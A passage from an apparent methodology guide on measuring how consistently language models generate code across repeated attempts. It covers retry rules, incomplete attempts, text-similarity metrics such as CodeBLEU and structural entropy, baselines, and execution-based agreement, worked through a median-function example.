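Performing evenly across tasks is different from performing consistently across attempts. GPT-4o did not finish the nine-subtask prompt after an early error, and a single run per prompt cannot show whether it would fail that way again. The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet models had poor results mostly because they repeatedly left out the pressure in simulations that required it. The scoring also penalized every later step that depended on a failed one, so this omission could lose a model much of the credit for a task. When Campbell and colleagues supplied a default pressure, both models came close to the best, so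 a highly repeatable error had made them look erratic.

The coefficient of variation also depends on the mean. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives a coefficient of 0.11 when the mean is 90% and 0.33 when it is 30%. An evaluator who wants to know how consistently an agent completes a task should repeat that task and report the mean and standard deviation separately.

### Which failures to retry

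A retry is fair when the failure was unrelated to what the model wrote. Otherwise it gives the system a second chance that its users may not have. If a system completes 80% of its attempts, one retry after each failure would raise the apparent rate to 96%.

| What happened | How to count it | What to retry |
|---|---|---|
| The provider was down or rejected the request because of traffic | Not yet an attempt, but log it | The same request, up to a fixed number of times |
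| The model refused | Incomplete | Nothing |
| The answer hit the output limit | Incomplete | Nothing, unless the limit was wrong, in which case the whole batch |
| The script found no code | Incomplete if the response contains no usable code | The extraction, on the saved response |
| The program timed out or ran out of memory | Incomplete if it happens again | The same program, not the request |

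Even after an outage, retrying until something arrives can bias the results toward short answers, because long answers take more time to arrive and are more likely to be interrupted by a dropped connection. This is a reason to cap the retries and report how many there were. A company that depends on the service may also want a separate rate that counts outages as failures, because its customers will experience them.

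The setup partly determines how many attempts end early. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work at a computer's command line, allows eight hours per task, so the strongest models rarely run out of time. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 struggled to stay within that limit, and used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens, so some of Sonnet 5's incomplete attempts may reflect the setting more than the model.

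The maintainers also removed two tasks because of refusals. Removing them is reasonable in a test of skill, but someone choosing a system would want to know how often it refuses.

It is harder to tell whether the model or the machine caused a crash. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Under the strictest, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its allotment, 5.8% of tasks failed with infrastructure errors. Tripling the allotment cut these errors to 2.1% but did not measurably change the success rate, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. With no limit, errors fell to 0.5% and success rose by almost four percentage points, partly because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory.

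On one task, some models started by installing large data science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others solved the task with Python's standard library. If an evaluator discarded every memory crash as a fault of the machine, the models that installed the large packages would get an unfair advantage.

### When incomplete attempts drop out of the score

Scoring only the completed attempts is the simplest approach, but it can raise a system's score when more of its attempts fail to produce a program. In the median example, A and B pass all the tests while C and D fail some. Verdict agreement, the share of pairs that both pass or both fail, is 2/6 over the completed attempts. If C and D had also hit the output limit, only A and B would remain, and agreement would rise to 1/1 even though three of the five attempts produced no program.

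This selection effect can change the ranking of real systems. In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran eight agent configurations five times on each of 188 tasks. Each task is to improve existing Python code, for example its documentation or error handling, without changing its behavior. An output is valid if it is not empty and parses. The researchers checked whether each valid output preserved the original behavior, and they reported the pass rate among valid outputs only. For six of the configurations, the last column shows the approximate pass rate over all attempts, which is the reported pass rate multiplied by the valid-output rate.

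| Agent and model | Valid outputs | Pass rate among valid outputs | Pass rate over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.7% | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Aider, DeepSeek | 73.9% | 67.0% | 49.5% |
| Aider, GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 99.3% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Aider, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| Mini-SWE, GPT-4.1 | 98.4% | 4.8% | 4.7% |

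Aider with DeepSeek has the second-highest pass rate among valid outputs, two points above Codex. Over all attempts, it drops to fifth, about 15 points behind Codex. Its valid-output rate stayed between 71.3% and 76.0% in all five runs, so the drop was not caused by one bad run.

Mini-SWE with GPT-4.1 had the second-highest valid-output rate, 98.4% in every run. But few of its outputs passed the behavior checks, and those that did had an average improvement of 0.0 in every run. On tasks that spanned several files, none of its outputs passed, and Xue and colleagues left that result out of the averages instead of counting it as zero.

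The paper concludes that runs differ mostly in whether an output is valid and passes the checks, rather than in the improvement score. This is less clear than it seems. Improvement scores are much smaller numbers, so the same relative variation looks smaller. Codex's improvement score and pass rate each varied by roughly 3% of their average.

One remedy is to report the completion rate beside every other score. Another is to recalculate the score with the incomplete attempts included. In a success rate they count as failures, as in the last column above. In a comparison of pairs, an incomplete attempt counts as disagreeing with every other attempt. If m of n attempts are complete and the average score over the completed pairs is a, the recalculated score is:

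a × m(m−1) / (n(n−1))

For the five median attempts, this gives 2/6 × 12/20, or 0.20. If C and D had also hit the limit, the result would be 1 × 2/20, or 0.10, so the score now falls when more attempts fail. The formula works for any average over pairs, including text similarity.

If E were counted as another failed program, agreeing with C and D, four of the ten pairs would agree, and this broken attempt would raise agreement from 0.33 to 0.40. By the same rule, a system that never returned a program would score a perfect 1.

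The recalculated score should still be reported with the other two numbers. With many attempts and a completion rate of 80%, even programs that always agree would score only about 0.64, and readers could not tell from the score alone whether programs differed or were missing. When fewer than two attempts are complete, there are no pairs to compare, and evaluation software may silently leave the task out of the average, even though the task's recalculated score is zero.

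## Comparing the text of the programs

Comparing the text of complete programs is the quickest method because the evaluator doesn't need to run the code or have any tests. Textual consistency measures how much the code changes between attempts, which matters to anyone reading it, but it doesn't reliably show whether two programs do the same thing.

The evaluator extracts the code from each response, puts the programs into a common form, splits them into tokens, scores the similarity of every pair and averages the scores. Keeping the individual scores is useful because an average can hide clusters. Suppose ten programs form two groups of five, identical within each group and with nothing in common between groups. Of the 45 pairs, 20 score 1 and 25 score 0, so the mean is 0.44, the same as if every pair scored 0.44.

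The common form depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An automatic formatter removes differences in spacing, and a parser can drop the comments. But reviewers read comments too, so the evaluator should keep them when measuring how much a person would have to reread. Whether to keep variable names is harder to decide. Suppose another attempt were identical to C, except that it called the list `nums` and the sorted copy `a`. C has seven tokens when split at the spaces, and four of them would change. Replacing variable names with v1, v2 and so on, in order of appearance, would make the two programs identical.

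Tokens here are units of program text, not the units a model generates. The simplest method is to split at spaces, but this makes the last expression in program A, `(s[n//2-1]+s[n//2])/2`, a single token, while Python's rules divide it into 19. *CFCEval* (2025), which scores the security of generated code, refines its tokenizer because a whole line without spaces could otherwise become one token.

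### Edit similarity on the median programs

The edit distance between two programs is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer program puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer program

Turning C into A takes nine insertions and one substitution. A has 16 whitespace tokens, so the similarity is 1 − 10/16, or 0.38. The table gives this score for every pair of complete median programs, the same score computed with Python's tokens, and a measure of token overlap explained below.

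| Pair | Edit similarity, whitespace tokens | Edit similarity, Python tokens | Token overlap, whitespace tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| A–C | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| A–D | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| B–C | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| B–D | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| C–D | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With whitespace tokens, the textual consistency of the four programs is 0.33. If the truncated attempt E counts as different from all the others, it falls to 0.20.

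In every column, C and D are the most similar pair and A and B the least similar. But A and B return the same median for every non-empty list, while C and D return different values for any even-length list whose two middle values differ.

The choice of tokens more than doubles the score for B and C, from 0.14 to 0.32. Using single characters gives different scores, such as 0.94 for C and D. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, applied the character version to programs that describe traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars. Of the text measures they tried, it agreed best with the ratings of 11 experts. But they compared each program with a reference solution, not with other attempts, which can be similar and still all be wrong.

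### Other measures of similarity

Exact match is the strictest measure. *CodeEditor* (Li et al., 2022) counts two programs as a match when they have the same sequence of tokens. Another method compares hashes of the files, which are short fingerprints that change if any character does. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports the number of distinct hashes among 50 runs at temperature 0. The share of identical pairs is more informative than this count because it also depends on how often each file appears. With one prompt layout, the small model RNJ-1 produced the same file in 49 runs and a different one in the other. If each file had appeared 25 times, the count would still be two, but the share of identical pairs would fall from 0.96 to 0.49.

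Exact match also treats a changed comment the same as a rewritten program. In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced six distinct files, but the differences did not affect the property the study measured. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) similarly reports that about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's outputs on general prompts were distinct at temperature 0, but that the average word overlap between outputs was 0.89.

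The longest common subsequence is the longest list of tokens that appear in both programs in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. For A and C it has six tokens, which is 6/7 (0.86) of C's length but only 6/16 (0.38) of A's. A symmetric measure divides twice the common length by the combined length of the two programs, which gives 12/23, or 0.52.

Token overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct tokens that two programs share divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores order and repetition, so `a - b` and `b - a` score 1.

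CodeBLEU builds on BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU calculates the share of single tokens in a candidate text that also appear in a reference text, and does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. If A and B are split into tokens at whitespace, they have no run of three tokens in common, so their BLEU score is zero unless the software smooths it.

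Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, combine four scores, with equal weights in their worked examples:

1. The ordinary BLEU score.
2. A match on single tokens, in which keywords such as "return" weigh five times as much as other tokens.
3. The share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the candidate. A syntax tree records how the parts of a program nest, for example a division inside a return statement. This score leaves out the names at the ends of the branches.
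4. The share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the candidate. Each link records which variable another variable gets its value from, again without regard to names.

In one example from Ren and colleagues, two functions differ only in the name of a local variable. The pair scores 75.7 out of 100 on BLEU and 88.0 on CodeBLEU. In another example, one function returns `x` where the other returns `y`. That pair scores 95.5 on BLEU and 100 on the syntax match, although the functions compute different things. They added the data-flow score to catch such cases.

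CodeBLEU is asymmetric because its first two parts divide by counts from the candidate and its last two by counts from the reference. Repeated attempts have no reference, so the evaluator should score each pair in both directions and take the average.

Tree edit similarity applies the edit formula to syntax trees. The distance is the smallest total weight of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turns one tree into the other, and the divisor is the number of nodes in the larger tree. *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance* (Song, Lothritz and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called TSED. Comments and formatting don't affect the score, which can be computed only if both programs parse.

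### Which changes affect the scores

Plagiarism detection can test how these measures respond to particular kinds of edit. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) scored pairs of Java programs. In some pairs, one program was a disguised copy of the other, and in the rest the two were written independently. The table shows how often a randomly chosen copied pair scored higher than a randomly chosen independent pair. Guessing would give 0.5. CrystalBLEU is a variant of BLEU that leaves out the most common runs of tokens, and CodeBERTScore compares numerical representations that a neural network produces for the tokens.

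| How the copy was disguised | CodeBLEU | CrystalBLEU | TSED | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and formatting | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Renaming | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Changes to declarations | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Functions split, merged or given new parameters | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Loops and conditions replaced by equivalents | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
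| Decision logic rewritten | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The first three measures can still match a program to its original after renaming, but all of them do much worse once its structure changes. Repeated attempts often differ in structure, as A and B do. CodeBERTScore gave nearly every pair a score above 0.99, so it could hardly separate copied pairs from the others. It also processes only the first 512 tokens of a program.

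Ebrahim and Joy then removed comments, extra whitespace and import statements. CrystalBLEU's overall result rose from 0.850 to 0.879, passing the 0.864 of Dolos, a dedicated plagiarism detector. In a consistency study, however, removing the imports would hide that B depends on another module and A does not.

Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, looked at the opposite error, in which programs look alike but behave differently. In their example, a function checks whether a string is a palindrome by comparing characters from both ends. Changing `!=` to `==` produces a function with a surface similarity of 0.99 to the original, calculated as the average of edit similarity and syntax-tree similarity. A one-line version that compares the string with its reverse always gives the same answer as the original, but its surface similarity is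 only 0.48. The paper reports 0.00 agreement between the original and the altered function. This is too low in general, since both reject "abc", but they disagree on every palindrome except the empty string.

Dristi and Dwyer found that CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and a fourth measure, CodeScore, all give higher scores to programs that look more alike. CodeScore has this bias even though its model was trained on execution results. They also built a collection of 3,117 pairs of programs whose surface similarity does not match their similarity in behavior. On difficult pairs like these, CrystalBLEU lost 95.3% of its ability to distinguish equivalent programs from others. The pairs were chosen to be hard, so the loss would probably be smaller on ordinary repeated attempts.

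### Structural entropy

Most of these measures come from research that compares a program with a reference solution. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy*, designed one for repeated attempts. It compares how often small pieces of syntax occur in each program:

1. Parse both programs into syntax trees.
2. At every node, record its type and the types of its immediate children. A stricter version also records the exact text at the ends of the branches.
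3. Count each distinct pattern and divide by the program's total. This gives two lists of proportions, P and Q.
4. Average P and Q to get a third list, M.
5. Calculate the entropy H of each list, which is −Σ p log₂ p over its proportions p. Entropy is higher when the proportions are spread over more patterns.
6. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon similarity, 1 − [H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2].

The similarity is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the programs have no patterns in common. For example, suppose each program has two patterns in equal proportions, and the programs share one pattern. P and Q then each have an entropy of 1. In M, the shared pattern has a proportion of one half and the other two have a quarter each, so the entropy of M is 1.5 and the similarity is 0.5.

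The method ignores where a pattern occurs. A program that sorts a list in place and then reverses it has the same patterns as one that reverses the list and then sorts it, so the two programs get a score of 1, even though the first leaves the list in descending order and the second in ascending order.

Song and colleagues also propose a structural cross-entropy ratio, H(Q) / H(P,Q), where H(P,Q) is −Σ P log₂ Q. Its value depends on which program comes first. The ratio can exceed 1, and it can equal 1 when P and Q differ, contrary to what the paper states. If Q is (0.75, 0.25) and P is (1, 0), the ratio is 1.95. If all of Q's patterns are equally common, the ratio is 1 for any P made up of those patterns. The Jensen–Shannon score has neither problem, so it is the safer choice.

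They asked three small models for five programs per prompt and averaged each measure over the ten pairs of programs. The Python tasks came from BigCodeBench and the SQL queries from Spider. The last column uses the stricter, exact-text version.

| Model and language | pass@1 | pass@5 | BLEU | TSED | Jensen–Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Python | 28.9% | 48.1% | 0.428 | 0.785 | 0.898 |
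| Qwen2.5 7B, Python | 33.9% | 48.2% | 0.596 | 0.765 | 0.913 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Python | 37.3% | 51.7% | 0.614 | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQL | 67.3% | 82.4% | 0.495 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SQL | 71.6% | 79.0% | 0.770 | 0.921 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, SQL | 78.7% | 86.0% | 0.664 | 0.927 | 0.946 |

On Python, Llama is the least consistent model by BLEU and Jensen–Shannon similarity but the most consistent by TSED. The differences in the last two columns are small and have no error estimates, so the data may not support any ranking by structure. Any two Python programs share many small patterns, and the paper gives no score for unrelated programs, so the high Jensen–Shannon scores may not support its interpretation that the generated programs are broadly similar in structure.

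The table also shows how variety among attempts helps when one success is enough. With one attempt, Llama solved fewer tasks than Qwen2.5 in both languages. With five, it matched Qwen2.5 on Python and surpassed it on SQL. Variety helps only if the differences affect correctness, since programs that differ just in their variable names all pass or all fail.

### When similar text is useful

A team that regularly regenerates code has a practical reason to want similar text. If program B replaces program A, the version history shows a change to every line except `def median(xs):`. A reviewer then has to check a new function that behaves like the old one. To measure this kind of similarity, the evaluator should keep comments, names and formatting, and could count changed lines instead of tokens, because reviewers usually see changes line by line.

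Comparing text can also reveal changes that ordinary tests don't, such as a new dependency. It's better to compare the imports directly than to rely on a general score to reflect them. Of the four median programs, only B imports anything, so three of the six pairs have the same imports. B's `statistics` module comes with Python and is probably harmless, but an outside package could bring its own bugs, updates and license terms. An evaluator can also compare function names or database tables if other code relies on them.

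Researchers who publish an analysis of generated code can use textual consistency to estimate whether someone repeating the study would see similar programs. If the scores are low, they should publish the programs as well as the prompts. Programs with different text can still lead to the same findings. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) supports an earlier argument that researchers should compare repeated runs by meaning rather than surface form.

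### Choosing a baseline

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the programs would have been anyway. Programs in the same language share keywords and punctuation, and a prompt that supplies a function signature gives them more text in common. *CrystalBLEU* (2022) points out that programming languages are more verbose than natural languages and have stricter syntax, which affects BLEU scores.

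If each of the four median programs began with the same 20-token license notice, the edit distances would stay the same, but the programs would be longer, so the mean edit similarity would rise from 0.33 to 0.76. The notice would also reverse the order of some pairs. A and C are more similar than B and C without it (0.38 against 0.14), but less similar with it (0.72 against 0.78). The evaluator should therefore remove any text that the prompt supplied or that every program has to contain.

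Program length also affects edit similarity. B has six whitespace tokens and A has 16, so their similarity could not exceed 6/16 even if every token of B appeared in A. One substitution lowers the score by 0.14 in a seven-token program but by only 0.001 in a 700-token program. Longer programs can therefore look more consistent even when they contain more differences.

A useful baseline is the similarity between programs that different models write for the same task. They share the language, the prompt and the demands of the problem, so any extra similarity within one model's attempts reflects that model's consistency. If w is the mean similarity within a model and b is the mean between models, the share of the possible improvement over the baseline is:

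(w − b) / (1 − b)

This is 1 when a model's programs are identical and 0 when they are no more alike than programs from different models.

A security study shows why the baseline matters. In *From Theory to Practice*, Shahzad, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o generate examples of vulnerable code five times for each of 615 attack patterns. They measured similarity with CodeBERT, a neural network that turns code into a list of numbers. The Java examples scored above 0.99, and the paper concludes that GPT-4o "consistently produces the same output under identical conditions."

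The paper's comparison between models undermines this conclusion. On Java, GPT-4o's similarity to itself was 0.9938, and its average similarity to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.9934. By the formula above, GPT-4o achieved only about 7% of the possible improvement. Llama 3 was less similar to itself (0.9894) than to GPT-4o (0.9914), so its result would be negative. Shahzad and colleagues interpret the high scores between models as further evidence of consistency. More likely, this measure gives almost any two programs for the same task a high score, as CodeBERTScore did in the plagiarism study.

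Models trained on much of the same public code may write similar programs, which would make this baseline hard to exceed. Pairs of programs for different tasks give a lower baseline, which shows how much similarity comes from the programming language alone. Reporting both baselines shows how much of its scale a measure covers in practice.

Small differences in similarity scores also need to be interpreted with caution. *Out of the BLEU* tested whether similarity to a reference could predict which of two models people would prefer. For one-line Python programs, none of the measures could do so with 95% certainty when the models' scores were less than five points apart. For a set of more uniform programs, a gap of two points was enough. These thresholds don't carry over directly to comparisons between attempts, but they show that the size of a meaningful difference depends on the kind of program.

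Scores from different measures are not comparable. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) provides an example with GeneBench, a tool that makes benchmark programs more complicated without changing what they do. Chen and colleagues ran GeneBench three times with different random seeds and compared the versions of each program. A genetic algorithm produced these versions, so they are not repeated attempts by a language model, but the comparison works the same way.

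CodeBLEU and cosine similarity, which here compares how often each token occurs, mostly gave scores between 0.60 and 0.80. Jaccard similarity gave averages between 0.40 and 0.64 for the same programs, so a reader might judge the versions fairly similar or mostly different depending on the measure. The paper calls them "notably different," but some of their similarity comes from the original program they share. Comparing each version with that original would show how much the tool had changed it. The language models tested on the three versions lost accuracy in a similar pattern each time, so the study's main result held up despite the differences in text.

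## Comparing what the programs do when run

Comparing the text of two programs does not show whether they behave alike. To find out, an evaluator runs every program on the same inputs and records each result. The table shows the results for the four complete median programs.

| Program | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [5] | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | pass |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | pass |
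| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | fail |
| D | 2 | 2 | 5 | fail |

A program's execution signature is the list of results it gives on a fixed list of inputs. For example, the signature of C is (2, 3, 5).

### Three levels of agreement

Two programs can agree in their verdict, in their output on a particular input, or in their whole signature.

Verdict agreement is the share of pairs that both pass or both fail. If c of n programs pass, it is:

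[C(c,2) + C(n−c,2)] / C(n,2)

For the median programs, verdict agreement is (1 + 1)/6, or 0.33. The formula uses only n and c, so on a single task verdict agreement gives no information beyond the success rate. It is also symmetrical, since seven passes out of ten give the same 0.53 as three.

Verdict agreement becomes informative when averaged over many tasks, because it shows whether the same tasks pass each time. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix software issues and prove the fixes correct, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 issues four times in each of several settings. The reported pass rates were all within 0.9 points of the four-run averages, but results on individual issues varied more.

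Output agreement is the share of inputs on which two programs return the same result, averaged over all pairs. A and B agree on all three inputs, and each of the other five pairs agrees on two, so the average is (1 + 5 × 2/3)/6, or 0.72. Counting the agreeing pairs for each input is quicker. If g programs return the same result, they form C(g,2) agreeing pairs. On [1, 2, 3, 4] the groups have sizes 2, 1 and 1, so one of the six pairs agrees. All six pairs agree on the other two inputs, and the average of 1, 1/6 and 1 is again 0.72.

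Signature agreement is the share of pairs that match on every input. Only A and B do, so it is 1/6, or 0.17.

The same four programs therefore score 0.72, 0.33 or 0.17 depending on the level. Output agreement is the most lenient measure because it gives partial credit. Two programs that differ on one test out of 100 have an output agreement of 0.99 but a signature agreement of 0, and if one of them passes, their verdicts also differ. Two failing programs have the same verdict no matter how much their outputs differ, as with C and D.

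Wrong outputs matter when engineers run several versions of a program and take the majority result. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) points out that whether this technique works depends on how often the programs fail on the same test cases, which pass@k does not measure. On [1, 2, 3, 4], a vote among A, C and D has no winner, which at least shows that there is a problem. If D were replaced by a second copy of C, the two copies would outvote A and the result would be 3.

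Some studies give a success rate a name that suggests consistency. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) defines "generation stability" as the share of attempts that pass validation. By this definition, a system that returned the same wrong program ten times would have a stability of 0, even though its output was consistent. The difference doesn't show in the paper's two completed experiments, because all ten attempts passed in each.

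### Agreement of all attempts at once

A stricter measure is the share of inputs on which all the programs agree. The four median programs agree on two of the three inputs, so the share is 0.67. This is close to the pairwise 0.72 here, but the two measures change differently as the number of attempts grows.

Suppose that on some input each program returns one result with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Any two programs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. All n agree with probability 0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ, which is 0.59 for five programs, 0.35 for ten and 0.12 for 20. This probability falls as n grows because a further attempt can break a unanimous result but never restore one. The expected mean agreement across pairs stays at 0.82, because each new pair has the same chance of agreeing.

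An all-attempt figure therefore means little without the number of attempts. Two studies that generated different numbers of programs can be compared if both calculate agreement among k programs, where k is no larger than the smaller of the two numbers. For each input, this agreement is the sum of C(g,k) over the groups of matching results, divided by C(n,k), where g is the number of programs in a group and n is the total number of programs. The result is then averaged over inputs. Setting k to 2 gives the pairwise mean, and setting it to n gives the all-attempt figure. The same counting method is used for pass^k, but with successes instead of matching results.

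### Grouping programs by signature

Programs with the same signature form a group. The median programs form three groups, {A, B}, {C} and {D}. Two numbers can summarize this grouping. The largest group's share is 2/4, or 0.5. The entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the groups' shares p, is 1.5 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all four programs had the same signature and 2 if all four differed.

Developers use groups mainly to choose a program or to decide whether to trust it. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) ran sampled programs and used the results to select among them. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) returns a program from the largest group if that group's share reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise returns nothing. With a threshold of 0.6, it would return nothing for the median task.

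Both numbers depend on how many attempts there were. With one attempt, the largest share is always 1, and with four attempts, the entropy can't exceed 2 bits. The number of distinct signatures divided by the number of attempts has the same problem. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this ratio tended to fall as samples grew. They proved that it goes to zero as the number of programs grows if a model can produce only finitely many behaviors, and they used a pairwise measure instead whenever the number of programs varied.

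The largest share also tends to look high. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) uses it to measure how consistent verdicts are in a test of a pipeline that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Each of 26 prompts ran ten times with four Claude models and two versions of the pipeline, and on average about 81% of runs reached the most common verdict. If each verdict were a coin flip, the average would still be 62%. When ten runs split 8–2, the largest share is 0.80, but only 29 of the 45 pairs of runs agree, a rate of 0.64.

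An average share also does not show how many prompts are fully stable. Claude Opus 4.8 with the second version gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 11 prompts, more than any other combination, and its average was 82.7%. Sonnet 4.6 with the same version did so on only 10 prompts but had a higher average of 85.8%.

### When a program raises an error

Attempt E was truncated, so it has no signature. If it is counted as disagreeing with every other attempt, output agreement falls from 0.72 to 0.43 under the formula given earlier for incomplete attempts.

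Errors on particular inputs need a separate rule. All four complete programs raise an exception, Python's term for a runtime error, when given an empty list. A, C and D raise an IndexError because they look for an element that isn't there. B raises a StatisticsError, which the statistics module uses to report that an empty list has no median. Adding the empty list as a fourth input gives these results:

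| Rule for exceptions | Pairwise output agreement |
|---|---|
| An exception never matches anything | 0.54 |
| Exceptions match if they have the same type | 0.67 |
| Any two exceptions match | 0.79 |

The right rule depends on the calling code. If it only needs the function to reject an empty list, the programs agree. If it catches only StatisticsError, A would crash it and B would not.

Ouyang and colleagues treated two exceptions as the same if their messages matched. This can be stricter than comparing exception types, because some messages contain data, such as the missing key when a Python dictionary lookup fails. They also reported agreement with exceptions excluded, which shows how much of a score comes from programs failing in the same way. On the CodeContests benchmark, excluding them lowered pairwise agreement from 0.27 to 0.19.

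Shypula and colleagues wanted to measure useful variety, so they chose a rule that would mislead in a consistency study. They call a program invalid if it raises an error or returns nothing on any test, and they set the distance between two invalid programs to zero so that broken code doesn't count as variety. On the first three inputs, five of the six pairs of median programs count as different. Adding the empty list makes all four programs invalid, so no pair counts as different. Signature agreement, used as a consistency score, would then rise from 0.17 to 1.

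### Choosing the inputs

Output agreement is an average over inputs, so it depends on which inputs the evaluator picks. The median programs always agree on lists of odd length, but only A and B agree on lists of even length with two different middle values. If a fraction e of the inputs are such even-length lists and the rest have odd length, output agreement is 1 − 5e/6, which is 1 when e is zero, 0.72 when it is one third and 0.58 when it is half. Because the choice of inputs alone can change the score this much, evaluators should compare two systems on identical inputs.

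An existing test suite is the obvious source of inputs. Its inputs are valid, and its expected outputs let the evaluator calculate verdicts too. But test suites are often short, and an agreement score doesn't require expected outputs, so evaluators can generate as many extra inputs as they like. A fuzzer can do this automatically by altering existing inputs or drawing values of the right type. A language model can also write inputs, as in the functional clustering method. It may produce an empty list where a random generator wouldn't, but it may also miss the same cases as the model that wrote the code.

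Some generated inputs tell the evaluator nothing. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, suggest three checks, among others:

- the share of inputs on which at least one program returns a result without crashing
- the share of inputs that are distinct once they are in a common format
- the share of all runs that crash

If the first is low, the generator is probably producing inputs that the task doesn't allow, such as a list of words for the median function. Agreement on those inputs is weak evidence about the programs.

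Ideally, the mix of test inputs would match what users will supply. An evaluator who doesn't know that mix can report agreement separately for ordinary inputs and edge cases. For the median programs, reporting agreement separately for odd-length and even-length lists would also reveal the fault.

### Deciding whether two results match

Types cause the first difficulty. On [2, 2], A and B return 2.0 because they divide, while C and D return 2. These values are equal in Python, but Shypula and colleagues converted every result to text together with its type. Their method would count the two values as different and lower agreement on that input from 1 to 0.33. Comparing types makes sense if the results go into a file or a strictly typed system, but elsewhere it is probably too strict. NaN, the value that stands for an undefined number, causes the opposite problem. One NaN does not equal another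 in Python, so two programs that both return it seem to disagree unless the evaluator handles the case.

Decimals need a tolerance, since two correct programs may add numbers in a different order and round differently. A relative tolerance, such as one part in a million, suits results of very different sizes, but near zero it also needs a small absolute one. Grouping outputs by tolerance can leave the number of groups unclear. With a tolerance of 0.015, for example, 1.00 matches 1.01 and 1.01 matches 1.02, but 1.00 does not match 1.02. Rounding first gives definite groups but can separate two values that are almost equal. The pairwise mean avoids both problems because it doesn't require groups.

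If the order of items in a result doesn't matter, the evaluator should sort them before comparing. Converting the result to a set would discard repeated items. Some tasks have several right answers. For example, two programs that look for the shortest route through a network may return different routes of equal length, and both be correct. An evaluator who cares about correctness can check that each route is valid and compare their lengths. Someone who needs to reproduce the same route should compare the routes themselves.

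Programs that use random numbers or the current time may give different results each time they run on the same input. Fixing the random seed and the clock helps, but two programs that draw random numbers in a different order will still give different results. Running every program twice on each input is worthwhile. If a program's two results differ, its differences from other programs are partly due to its own randomness, and the evaluator should instead compare a stable property, such as the length of a shuffled list and the items in it.

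Time limits also affect agreement, because a program that takes about as long as the limit may finish on one run and not on the next. The evaluator should repeat such runs on an idle machine. Ouyang and colleagues allowed three seconds per problem, and He and colleagues allowed 0.2 seconds per input. Ouyang and colleagues also ran the tests one at a time to prevent them from interfering with each other.

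Finally, each run needs its own isolated environment. Shypula and colleagues used Docker containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. Isolation protects the evaluator's files and keeps one program from affecting another's results, for example by leaving behind a file that the next one reads. Even within a single process, a function that sorts its input in place changes the list that the next function receives, so each function should get a fresh copy. The altered list can also count as part of the result, because a median function that reorders the caller's data behaves differently from A even if it returns the same number.

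### A distance-aware measure

Grouping by signature treats two programs that differ on one input out of ten the same as two that differ on all ten. He and colleagues propose a measure that takes the amount of difference into account. For each pair of groups i and j, they calculate a distance dᵢⱼ, which is the average cost over the inputs. The costs are:

| Results on an input | Cost |
|---|---|
| Equal outputs | 0 |
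| Different outputs | 1 |
| One output and one error | 1 |
| Errors of different types | 0.8 |
| Errors of the same type | 0.6 |

Semantic distance entropy (SDE) weights the distances by the groups' shares p:

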